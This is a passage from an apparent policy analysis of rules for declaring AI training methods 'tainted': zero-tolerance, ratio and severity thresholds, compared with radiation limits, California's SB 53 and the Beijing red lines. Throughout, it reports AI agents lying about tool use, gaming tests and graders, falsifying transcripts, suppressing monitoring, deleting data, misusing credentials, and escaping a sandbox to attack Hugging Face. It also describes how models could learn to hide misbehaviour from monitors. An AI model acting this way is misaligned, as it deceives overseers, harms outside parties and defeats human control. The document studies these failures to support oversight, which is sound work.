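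Governments that want a general halt can also agree to one directly. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot." Limits on computation apply before training starts and do not depend on how many replies someone reads. A zero-tolerance taint rule would reach a similar result less reliably. It might attract governments that only meant to stop a few unusually bad methods, and they would have a strong reason not to enforce it once they saw how much it covered.

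### What the rule would reward

A zero-tolerance rule would discourage thorough testing, because any method would fail if someone looked hard enough. If a model lied about tools at GPT-5.4's rate, a developer that checked only 100 replies would have an 81% chance of finding no violations, while one that checked 10,000 would almost certainly find at least one. The more careful developer would lose its training method even though the two developers' models were equally honest.

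The same incentive would apply to incident reports. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only after expanding its search. Under a zero-tolerance rule, that search would have given an inspector another reason to halt Anthropic's training, and the company would have lost nothing by not searching.

Developers could also make misbehavior harder to see. OpenAI's grader relies on a model's written reasoning to identify fabricated facts, so a developer could help its models pass by training them to leave doubts out of that reasoning. Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes could likewise favor models that recognize when they are being tested. Either could happen without the developer intending it, if the developer kept only the versions that passed.

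The problem arises partly because developers run the tests themselves and can avoid running them. Food companies don't have the same freedom under the Delaney Clause, because they must show that an additive is safe to get approval to sell it. An agreement could similarly require approval for each training method and have outside inspectors check it. Developers would still control much of what inspectors can see, as they did in the incident investigations.

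Outside inspectors would bring a different risk, selective enforcement. If every method would fail given enough testing, whoever chose which developers to test would largely decide which ones to halt. A government could direct inspectors toward a rival's models, and every resulting designation would be correct under the rule.

To prevent this, the parties could test every method on the same number of replies. With 1,000 replies, a method whose models lied about tools at GPT-5.4's rate would fail 87% of the time, and a method with a hundredth of that rate would fail only 2% of the time. The parties would also have to limit repeat attempts, because if a developer could submit ten fresh models trained with the first method, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would pass. But a fixed number of replies turns zero tolerance into a limit on the rate of misbehavior. With 1,000 replies,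 a method would have an even chance of passing at about 70 faults per 100,000 replies. The parties would have set that limit by choosing a sample size, without deciding how much misbehavior to accept.

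## Relative thresholds: comparing a method with ordinary training

A relative threshold makes the parties decide openly how much misbehavior to accept, as a multiple of the rate for an agreed reference method.

### The ratio rule

Suppose a method's models misbehave *a* times in *n* replies, and the reference models misbehave *b* times in *m* replies. Then

ratio = (a / n) / (b / m)

Chance affects both counts, so an inspector would also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. The parties would declare the method tainted if the lower end of that interval exceeded an agreed factor, k. Using the lower end gives the developer the benefit of the doubt.

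When misbehavior is uncommon, the interval runs approximately from the ratio divided by F to the ratio multiplied by F, where

F = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

If a method produces 450 instances in 100,000 replies and the reference produces 200 in 100,000, the ratio is 2.25 and F is about 1.18, so the interval runs from about 1.9 to 2.7. The parties would designate the method if k were 1.5 but not if k were 2, even though the best estimate is above 2.

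With 300,000 replies from each model and the same rates, the lower end would rise to 2.04, and the threshold would also trigger at k = 2. Small samples therefore favor the developer, so the agreement would have to set a minimum number of replies.

The rule hardly works for rare acts. If the method's models do something three times in 100,000 replies and the reference models do it once, the ratio is 3, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 29. The method could be safer than the reference or far more dangerous. To show that a ratio of 3 exceeds 2, an inspector would need about 96 instances from the method's models and 32 from the reference models. If the reference models commit the act once in 100,000 replies, that takes 3.2 million replies from each set of models. It also means waiting for far too many instances when the act is as serious as disabling oversight.

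If the reference models never commit the act, the ratio is undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore add half an instance to every count and one reply to every total. With this correction, one instance from the tested method and none from the reference models gives a ratio of 3, with an interval from about 0.1 to 74.

Grader errors also distort the ratio. Suppose the true rates are 100 and 20 per 100,000, a ratio of 5, and the grader wrongly flags another 50 replies per 100,000 from each model. The measured rates are then 150 and 70, and the ratio falls to 2.1.

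Missed cases can also hide a difference if the new method produces an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates coding agents' misbehavior from 0 to 4. The monitor caught 97.6% of real cases that people had placed at level 3, where a reasonable user would strongly object. When the researchers removed the relevant category from its instructions, it still detected most cases but rated fewer than half of them that high. If a method taught its models a kind of misbehavior that the instructions didn't cover, its measured ratio for serious acts could therefore be less than half the true one.

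### Four possible references

The rule also depends on what the inspector divides by. The table compares four candidates.

| Reference | Cost | Access needed | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | Low, since the model already exists | Both models and, ideally, private conversation logs | Let the rate rise a little with each release, or follow a bad model with a slightly better one |
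| The field's median | One shared test for every model | Ordinary access to the models and a test that developers cannot see | Tune models to the shared test, or enter many bad models |
| A frozen reference recipe | One training run, then retesting whenever the test changes | A published recipe and stored weights | Argue for a lax recipe during negotiations |
| A control run without the suspect component | A repeat of some or all of the training, preferably several times | The full recipe, its training environments and enough computing power | Remove the wrong component, or train the control badly |

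Developers already use their previous model as a reference. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.5 write replies to conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment. From these replies, OpenAI predicted that the new model would misrepresent whether it had completed work about 30% less often and conceal uncertainty 10% less often.

The comparison is more reliable when both models are simulated. OpenAI's simulated rates of misaligned behavior for GPT-5.5 differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5, so dividing a simulated rate by a real one could cross a threshold of k = 1.5 through measurement error alone. If the simulation is off in the same way for both models, much of the error cancels. OpenAI's statistical test used a 10% significance level and did not correct for checking many categories. If 20 categories had not changed at all, it would flag up to two of them on average.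 Such a test is reasonable for deciding what to investigate but too loose for deciding to halt a training method.

The bigger weakness is that the previous model may have been unusually bad. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Sol had committed level-3 acts more often than GPT-5.5, in about 0.25% of tasks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The GPT-5.5 card gives a rate of 0.01%, which suggests a 25-fold rise, but OpenAI warns that the severity levels are not directly comparable between cards. If the true rise was tenfold, Astra would easily pass a comparison with Sol while misbehaving five times as often as GPT-5.5.

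The field's median is harder for one developer to manipulate, and outsiders could measure it. OpenAI has had five of its own models answer the same public WildChat conversations, so a shared set of prompts is practical. But the choice of test would affect the verdict, because the same models rank differently on different tests. Someone would also have to decide which models belong to the field, and whether a developer's ten small variants count once or ten times.

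High rates cause a further problem. The median cheating rate among the five *CheatBench* agents compared earlier was 72%, so setting k to 2 would put the limit at 144%, which no model can exceed. Drafters could instead compare odds, the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating. Doubling the odds would put the limit at 84%.

A baseline set by a frozen recipe stays the same when developers change their usual training methods. The parties would pick a documented training method, train a model with it and keep the weights. Open recipes such as those for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 could serve. Keeping the weights is better than keeping only the scores because tests change, and an inspector with the weights can run the old model on the new test. OpenAI, for example, altered its simulation so much between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts.

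The drawback is that the reference model becomes outdated, and a much more capable model could have a higher rate of misbehavior simply because it can find more shortcuts. The parties would occasionally need to update the recipe and, each time, renegotiate how much misbehavior is normal.

Only a control run can show that a particular component caused the difference, but it is also the most expensive option and requires the most cooperation. One control run may not be enough, because the results of training vary by chance. In the UK experiment, two models trained with the same recipe differed by a factor of 1.7 in how often they framed a colleague. The interval calculated earlier allows for chance in the replies but not in the training, so the designation of a method should draw on several models, whichever reference the parties choose.

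Developers could not afford a control run for every release, and the cheaper references do not show whether the training method caused the misalignment. The most workable arrangement is probably to screen methods against a frozen reference and require control runs only for those that exceed the limit.

### Testing the rule on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT let us test the rule on a routine release, with GPT-5.2 as the reference for GPT-5.4. They analyzed about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies, and the lower ends assume one graded reply per conversation.

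| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Ratio | Lower end of interval | Values of k that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 1.54 | 1.5, barely |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | Neither |

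None of the other 15 categories would trigger either limit. Extremist content has the highest ratio of all 20, but GPT-5.2 produced only about two instances in the whole sample, so the interval is very wide.

With k set to 2, GPT-5.4's training method would have exceeded the threshold for lying about tools and for calculator hacking. The agreement would have to specify whether one category is enough to designate a method as tainted. GPT-5.4 also improved in seven categories. For example, it asked for unnecessary confirmation 17.6 times per 100,000 replies, down from 45.0.

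### Was it a false alarm?

The alarm correctly signaled that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools more often than GPT-5.2. Chance is very unlikely to explain a lower end of 2.7. A change in what users asked for is also an unlikely explanation, because Williams and colleagues' forecast, based on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, was close to the rate they later measured. A change in the tools or the system prompt could still explain part of the increase, and the training method would not have caused either change.

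Despite the alarm, the method was probably not unusually dangerous. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's result about once in 480 replies. That is a problem for someone relying on the answer, but it is much less serious than an attempt to escape human control. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.4 committed level-3 acts in 0.01% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had used its early estimates for GPT-5.4 as a check for serious regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. A threefold rise in lies about tools fits that conclusion only if such lies are not among the most concerning. (The more accurate forecast came later, after the researchers had improved the simulation.)

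OpenAI found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, so the fault seems to have gone away without a halt to the method. This also suggests that a halt would have been excessive.

OpenAI does not treat a relative increase as decisive. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and the company accepted the rise because the absolute rate stayed low. That is sensible when the numbers are this small, although OpenAI also wanted to release the model.

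GPT-5.6 Sol is a better argument for relative comparisons. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. It had deleted data without asking and used credentials without authorization. According to Transformer, METR found that Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. In July, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the attacking agents, so the earlier increase did not exactly predict the attack, but an inspector who investigated Sol because of it would have been examining a model that later took part.

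The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens when a method exceeds the threshold. If exceeding k = 2 leads to a control run and a closer look at serious acts, flagging GPT-5.4 takes some time and computing power. If exceeding it halts the method automatically, the parties would have stopped a major developer's training over a fault that the developer could apparently fix.

### Radiation protection as a precedent

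Radiation regulators also have to control a hazard that has a background level nobody can eliminate. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) estimates that natural sources, such as radon gas and cosmic rays, give people an average dose of about 3.0 millisieverts (mSv) a year, with averages ranging from 1 to 14 mSv. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its likely effect on health.

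Regulators permit much smaller additions. The International Atomic Energy Agency's usual criterion for exempting a planned activity from regulation is 0.01 mSv a year, one three-hundredth of the average background. It allows up to 1 mSv from situations that arise only occasionally. The British advisory committee COMARE (2025) cites a scale that rates planned public doses below 0.01 mSv as minimal, with a cancer risk of less than one in a million. The UK government legally limits the public's exposure from all artificial radioactivity in food and the environment to 1 mSv a year.

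These limits apply to the added dose and don't scale with the background. A rule with k = 2 would let a nuclear plant add 3 mSv to an average person's dose, 300 times the exemption level and three times the UK limit. Where the background is 14 mSv, the plant could add another 14, so people exposed to the most natural radiation would get the least protection from artificial radiation.

The precedent therefore supports subtracting the reference rate instead of dividing by it. Per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 added about 142 lies about tools and about four pieces of extremist content, although extremist content had the higher ratio. Subtraction also cancels false alarms that affect both models equally. In the earlier example with rates of 100 and 20, the difference is 80 whether or not the grader's 50 mistakes are added to both.

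Regulators could choose 0.01 mSv because they had a common unit of dose and an estimate of the cancer risk from a given dose. Nobody has a similar unit for misbehavior. An inspector cannot say whether 142 more lies about tools are worse than four more pieces of extremist content without judging how much harm each one does.

A threshold set as a multiple of the background would also change whenever scientists measured the background better. UNSCEAR's previous estimate was 2.4 mSv. It attributes the increase to better methods and more varied data, including radon estimates that now cover more than 60% of the world's population, up from less than 40%, and says actual exposure has not necessarily changed. With k at 2, the permitted addition would still have grown by a quarter. The threshold would also depend on the population chosen, since Australia's background is much lower than the world average,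 according to ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026).

A deeper difference is that developers create the background in AI and can change it. Blank and colleagues nearly eliminated a model's sycophancy by swapping the labels in its training data. In radiation protection, some of the background is beyond reasonable control. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) explains in a draft on the scope of radiation protection that laws may exclude such exposures, including cosmic rays at ground level and the radioactive potassium in the human body. Unlike electricity producers, who gain nothing from stronger cosmic rays, AI developers may also profit from a high background, because screening training tasks takes time and users sometimes like flattery.

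People usually demand stricter control of artificial radiation than of natural radiation, as ICRP Publication 104 observes. By that standard, baseline misalignment deserves less tolerance than a natural background would, because companies created it.

Radon is probably the closest comparison, because it is natural but people can reduce it in buildings. The ICRP draft suggests excluding ambient radon only below a certain concentration. Drafters could similarly tolerate the part of baseline misalignment that no developer knows how to remove and count the rest against the method. They might estimate the tolerable part from the lowest rate any comparable developer has achieved, after checking that the low rate is genuine.

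### When the baseline moves

Developers' training choices determine the background rate of misbehavior, so developers can raise it together. If competition leads all of them to train on poorly screened tasks and every method's misbehavior rate triples, each method's ratio to the field's median stays the same, and the increase doesn't trigger the rule.

Using the previous model as the reference allows the same drift within a single company. If every release misbehaves 1.8 times as often as the one before, each passes at k = 2. After five releases, a rate of 200 per 100,000 has become about 3,780, almost 19 times the original. With a frozen reference, the first release has a ratio of 1.8 and passes, but the second has a ratio of 3.2 and, with enough data, fails.

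A relative threshold has the opposite problem when ordinary training improves. If the field's median falls from 200 to 50 per 100,000, the ratio for a method that still produces 200 rises from 1 to 4. The parties would then designate the method as tainted even though its models behave as before.

That result is defensible. Regulators often raise standards once a safer product exists, and a developer that ignores a cheap fix deserves little sympathy. But the finding would then mean that the method is outdated, not that it has proved dangerous. A deadline for adopting the better method would suit that situation better than an immediate halt.

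A frozen reference protects the unchanged method but becomes too lenient as the field improves. If the reference stays at 200 while the typical misbehavior rate falls to 50, a new method with a rate of 390 would pass at k = 2, even though that is almost eight times the typical rate.

The parties could use a ratchet, which lowers the reference when the field improves and never raises it. This prevents drift but can penalize a developer for its own progress. If GPT-5.4's rate of needless confirmation became the reference for its successor, a return to GPT-5.2's rate would give a ratio of 2.6. With a large enough sample, that would trigger the k = 2 threshold, and the parties would halt a training method because its model asks for confirmation too often. Requiring a minimum absolute increase, as in radiation protection, would prevent the least reasonable halts, but the developer would still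 have some reason not to improve too much at once.

Developers may also train models specifically to pass the tests. Any rule based on measured rates carries this risk, but a published ratio gives developers a precise target. OpenAI says its system card for GPT-6 Astra explains how the alignment tests relate to the model's training and how evaluation awareness limits the results. An agreement could require every developer to disclose the same information, and inspectors could keep their own tasks secret or replay recent conversations. It would be harder to train a model for those conversations in advance, although the developer would usually control the conversation data.

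None of this helps if training teaches a model to hide its misbehavior from the monitor, since the model would then pass the ratio rule. METR (2026) warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

Drafters could make the rule two-sided, so that an unusually large fall also prompts an investigation. If a developer's ratio dropped to 0.2 in one release, it would have to show what it changed and why that should reduce the misbehavior itself. A developer that had solved the problem would then face extra scrutiny, but it should also be best able to explain the improvement. METR's warning implies that the explanation would not be enough without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

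## Severity-based thresholds: judging the act and not the count

A ratio is informative only after dozens of instances, which is too many to wait for when the act is disabling a monitor. A single instance can trigger a severity-based threshold. To use such a threshold, the parties have to agree on which acts are severe and describe them clearly enough that two inspectors reading the same transcript usually reach the same verdict.

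### What makes an act severe

Six features help separate severe acts from everyday faults. The most important is probably the act's target. People can find and correct most faults as long as their oversight works, but an act that disables a monitor, falsifies a log or misleads an evaluator can hide every other fault. Oversight here includes checks by the developer's staff and automated monitors, by outside evaluators and by regulators.

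An act is also stronger evidence of misalignment if nobody prompted it. Prompting ranges from a direct instruction, to a hint or a task with no honest solution, to an opportunity to misbehave that someone failed to block. OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

Persistence over many steps helps to rule out random slips. If a model slipped at random on 5% of steps, ten slips in a row would happen about once in ten trillion attempts. But real steps aren't independent. A model that starts from a mistaken premise will keep acting on it, as Mythos 5 did when it treated the internet as a simulation, so persistence does little to rule out a misunderstanding.

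Concealment makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. A model that deletes the record of what it did, or labels a malicious file as harmless, is behaving as though someone would object. Failing to mention something is weaker evidence, because models leave things out for many reasons.

Harm to outsiders matters because a developer can accept risks to its own systems but not to other people's. The act also matters only if the model has enough capability and access to cause harm. A chatbot that types a shutdown command into a conversation is harmless, but an agent with administrator rights running the same command might disable monitoring across a whole company.

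### SB 53's deception clause

Some of these features already appear in law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the law does not require a halt in either case.

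Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death resulting from the theft of a model's weights. The fourth concerns deception and requires no harm. The table covers each part of its wording.

| Wording | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier model" | More than 10^26 operations of training, including later stages | Smaller models, whatever they do |
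| "uses deceptive techniques" | An act, and one is enough | Mere ability to deceive; open sabotage |
| "against the frontier developer" | The developer is the one deceived | Deceiving users, outside evaluators or regulators |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The deception serves to get around oversight | A false claim to have finished some work |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Nobody built a test to provoke the deception | Deception in a test made to tempt the model into it |
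| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The act points to a far larger danger | Successful deception with small stakes |

The last phrase probably excludes the most. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

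"Increased" requires a comparison, and the law doesn't specify a baseline. If the baseline is the developer's previous model, the clause contains a relative threshold. If it is a model that never deceives, almost any deception of the developer would increase the risk slightly, and the dispute would be over whether it did so "materially."

The law's whistleblower protections, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, contain a second version of the clause. This version covers any foundation model, with no minimum amount of computation, so an act by a smaller model could fit this definition but not the first.

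The break-in at Hugging Face was the law's first prominent test. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

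The statute's exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to elicit hacking. The statute's other requirements explain the result better. Nobody died, METR found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive humans, and it would be hard to show that the attack demonstrated a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An official could still have argued the opposite, because some agents falsified parts of transcripts that they expected a grader to read, and the law specifically lists unsupervised cyberattacks.

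### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and Western countries. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, lists five things no AI system should do or be able to do. The first four are copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly increasing its power, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

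The fifth line is deception. It covers only cases where a system consistently misleads its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines. A model that hid its knowledge of virology from a regulator could cross this line, but one that falsely told a million users it had searched the web would not.

The red line is broader than SB 53 in other ways. It protects regulators as well as developers, requires only that the system "cause" a misunderstanding, whatever the system's purpose, and makes no exception for tests. It also concerns what a system can do, so an inspector wouldn't have to wait for an incident.

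A taint clause is weak if it applies only when a model "consistently" fools its regulator. Suppose a model fools its regulator in 30% of safety evaluations, which few people would call consistent. If its developer can submit it five times and needs only one pass, the model has an 83% chance of fooling the regulator at least once. Even if a model did fool its regulator consistently, the regulator would probably not know. Inspectors could detect this only in tests where they already knew the right answer, for example by giving a model a known skill and checking whether it hides it.

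The statement partly addresses this by making developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines. It does not bind any government, but according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

### A framework for escalating incidents

Neither text explains how to sort a mix of real incidents. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a procedure for deciding when an incident in one country should bring in others. It has three possible outcomes: "escalate" mobilizes an international response, "alert" shares information or support, and "discard" means no international action.

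An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that the incident is in scope. Three conditions then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly assist misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment.
- The developer can't confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents.

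The precedent for severity-based thresholds is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report after a single case. Gomez and colleagues chose conditions where there is little time to act, severe harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

If none of the three applies, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a cause with others in the past 30 to 90 days, depending on the type of cause, and counts related incidents together. The assessor then rates the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and a 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation. A lower rating can still lead to escalation if the incident spreads across borders or does irreversible damage with effects abroad. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have reached level 4 and could happen to other developers or in other countries.

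Gomez and colleagues considered including intent and rejected it, because an assessor can rarely establish it in the first hours and doesn't need it to decide whether to call for help. They then tried the procedure on ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code; mass sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
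| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The coding agent's case is the closest of the ten to what a taint clause is meant to catch. After a maintainer rejected its proposed code, the agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm at 2 or 3, because it affected one individual, and found no loss of control. The incident led to an alert only because similar retaliation by many agents could be severe. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so an inspector could not have ruled out that a person had told it to do this, and would have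 had no training method to examine.

The trial also shows how hard it is to apply a severity scale consistently. The paper rates the deepfakes at 3 in its test results and at 4 to 5 in its discussion. It recommends against excluding any field of use, yet discards the military case, which it considers the most severe of the ten, as out of scope. The deepfakes would have led to escalation at either rating because they crossed borders. A taint clause might have no second criterion like this, and the decision could then depend on whether the assessor wrote 3 or 4.

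Harms that never stop pose a further difficulty for severity-based thresholds. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the existence of such a harm is enough to escalate an incident, the incident stays escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to a rise above an agreed baseline instead, so even a framework built on severity needs a relative test for common harms.

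### Five acts graded

The six features can be used to grade the kinds of acts covered so far. In this illustrative grading, an act is severe if it targets overseers or harms outsiders, and if the model is capable enough for that to matter. The other three features help an inspector judge whether the act was an accident or a product of the test.

| Act | Targets overseers | Unprompted | Sustained | Concealed | Harms outsiders | Capable of serious damage | Grade |
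|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | No | Usually | No | No | No, only the user | Rarely | Minor |
| False report of tool use | Rarely | Usually | No | Yes | No, only the user | Rarely | Minor |
| Tampering with a test | Arguably | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Depends on the test | Intermediate |
| Attack on an outside system during an evaluation | Not mainly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Severe |
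| Sabotage of oversight | Yes | Varies | Varies | Often | Not directly | Yes | Severe |

Graders could disagree about every row. For example, a single flattering answer is minor, but Gomez and colleagues assessed psychological harm from chatbots, which sycophancy partly causes, as one pattern and escalated it. A grader who judges each answer separately would reach the opposite conclusion from one who judges their combined effects.

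A false report of tool use becomes much more serious if the reader is an overseer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a safety test on a new model, and the agent reports a pass without running the test. ChatGPT users encounter the same kind of falsehood, but this one could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

For tampering, graders can disagree about whether an ordinary coding test is a form of oversight. One grader might see a test of a date-sorting function as quality control. Another might point out that developers use such tests to decide which behavior to reward, so a model that rewrites them is interfering with its own training. A simpler rule would treat tampering as severe only when the test checks for something dangerous.

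People already interpret the attack on Hugging Face in different ways. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage.

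These readings are compatible, because a flawed environment explains why the agents could get out and their training may explain why they did. But a taint designation applies only to the training, so a grader who mostly blames the environment would see less reason to open a case.

Sabotage of oversight seems the clearest of the five, but the facts can be ambiguous. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites an OpenAI report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is unclear from "able to" whether the agents did so in ordinary work, or why. An agent might stop a monitoring program because it was using too much memory, without noticing what it was for.

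An agent that openly switched off its monitor could also escape all three texts. SB 53 requires deception, and the Beijing line on deception requires a misunderstanding about one of the other four lines. Under the escalation framework, the act would lead to no more than an alert if the developer could still shut the agent down and nobody was harmed. Drafters of a taint clause could not simply borrow language from these texts, since it might miss the act that worries them most.

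### Weak models, mild signs and provoked acts

Judging severity by capability and access can make a dangerous method look safe. Suppose one method produces two models, and each would try to disable a monitor in one of every 1,000 sessions where it could. The first is a chatbot with no such access, so it never tries, and its clean record isn't evidence about the method's safety. The second works as an agent in 20,000 sessions with access and tries about 20 times.

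Existing proposals tend to exempt weaker models. SB 53 sets its limit at 10^26 operations, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require only limited testing below "early-warning thresholds" of capability. That makes sense for deciding how dangerous a model is now. To judge a training method, inspectors would do better to give weak models simulated access and count their attempts, whether or not those attempts would have succeeded. Small models can be informative, since a 7-billion-parameter model in the UK experiment framed its colleague in 65% of trials. The model's capability would then determine how urgently to respond.

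A dangerous process might also show only mild signs. If a method's models attempt a severe act once in a million sessions and an inspector reviews 200,000, the inspector has about an 18% chance of seeing even one attempt. Gomez and colleagues also worry about a system that tests what it can access and what it can do unnoticed, without ever crossing a line. Incident databases would record no harm, though such probing may be the most important early warning of a loss of control. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

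Mild signs alone, though, justify only a closer search for severe acts, because the models in the June 2026 experiment cheated freely but did nothing worse.

Provoked acts are the hardest to interpret. All eight production Claude models that Anthropic put through its cybersecurity exercise committed severe acts, so if one such act were enough for a designation, the severity-based threshold would become another zero-tolerance rule. But ignoring provoked acts would deprive inspectors of most of their evidence, because nearly all the severe acts that developers have reported took place in tests. It would also give developers a reason to call as much of their work as possible an evaluation.

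Comparing models under the same provocation is more informative. In the simulated Hugging Face attack, a model trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while the production models never did. The scenario was artificial for all of them, so its artificiality can't easily explain the difference.

### A combined rule

The following rule is an illustration of how these pieces could fit together. No government or organization has proposed it.

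A case opens when a model commits a severe act, meaning an attempt to disable, evade or deceive oversight, or to harm outsiders or their systems. If the act took place in a test built to provoke it, the case opens only if the reference models do it clearly less often in the same test. The developer has 15 days to report the act, as under SB 53. Until the case closes, the developer may keep using the method but may not apply it in a larger training run. Inspectors first assume the worst reading that the evidence supports and downgrade it as they learn more, as Gomez and colleagues do with damage that may be irreversible.

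In the control run that follows, the developer, under supervision, trains several models with the suspected component and several without it, and inspectors test them all in the same scenarios. With three of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two groups, all equally likely if the component has no effect. The three models trained with it would then rank worst by chance only 5% of the time. With four of each, the chance is 1.4%. The parties would designate the method as tainted only if every model trained with the component did worse than every model trained without it and the difference exceeded an agreed minimum.

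Full training runs of the largest models would cost too much to repeat six times. The developer could instead start from a saved checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it added training environments to Mythos 5, or use smaller models. Starting from a checkpoint could miss a cause earlier in training, and using smaller models could miss one that appears only at scale. If the control run finds no difference, the case closes without a designation, although a regulator could still withdraw the model. If the developer refuses to do a control run, the parties presume that the method was responsible, in line with the principle in the Beijing statement that developers should carry the burden of proof.

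For frequent lesser acts such as flattery, the test compares a method's rate with that of a frozen reference and also requires a minimum absolute increase. A method that exceeds the limit gets a deadline for correction and extra tests for severe acts, but it isn't declared tainted for flattery alone.

A designation can also end. The developer changes the component named in the finding, trains new models, and submits them for testing on scenarios the developer hasn't seen. The parties lift the designation if these models do no worse than the controls and the inspectors tested enough of them to have detected the original difference.

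The rule would depend heavily on honest reporting. Developers usually see the warning signs first and, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to report them. International aviation rules address this by making prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of accident investigations. A taint clause can't go that far because a developer that reports an act may lose its method. But the clause could impose much harsher terms when inspectors discover an act that the developer hid.

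### The rule applied to three methods

The table shows how the rule would treat three methods on the evidence available.

| Method | Severe act | Control run | Relative test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine RLHF | None traced to it | Needed only if a case opens | May exceed the limit for sycophancy | Correction by a deadline, at most |
| Reinforcement learning on known hackable environments | Yes, in simulations | Smaller studies find more misalignment than in controls, though not always | Probably exceeds the limit for cheating | Designation for recipes like Hacker-Opus's |
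| The same, with inoculation prompting | Less common under ordinary prompts | One clean study finds scores close to the controls' | Depends on whether hacking during training counts | Usually no designation, with conditions |

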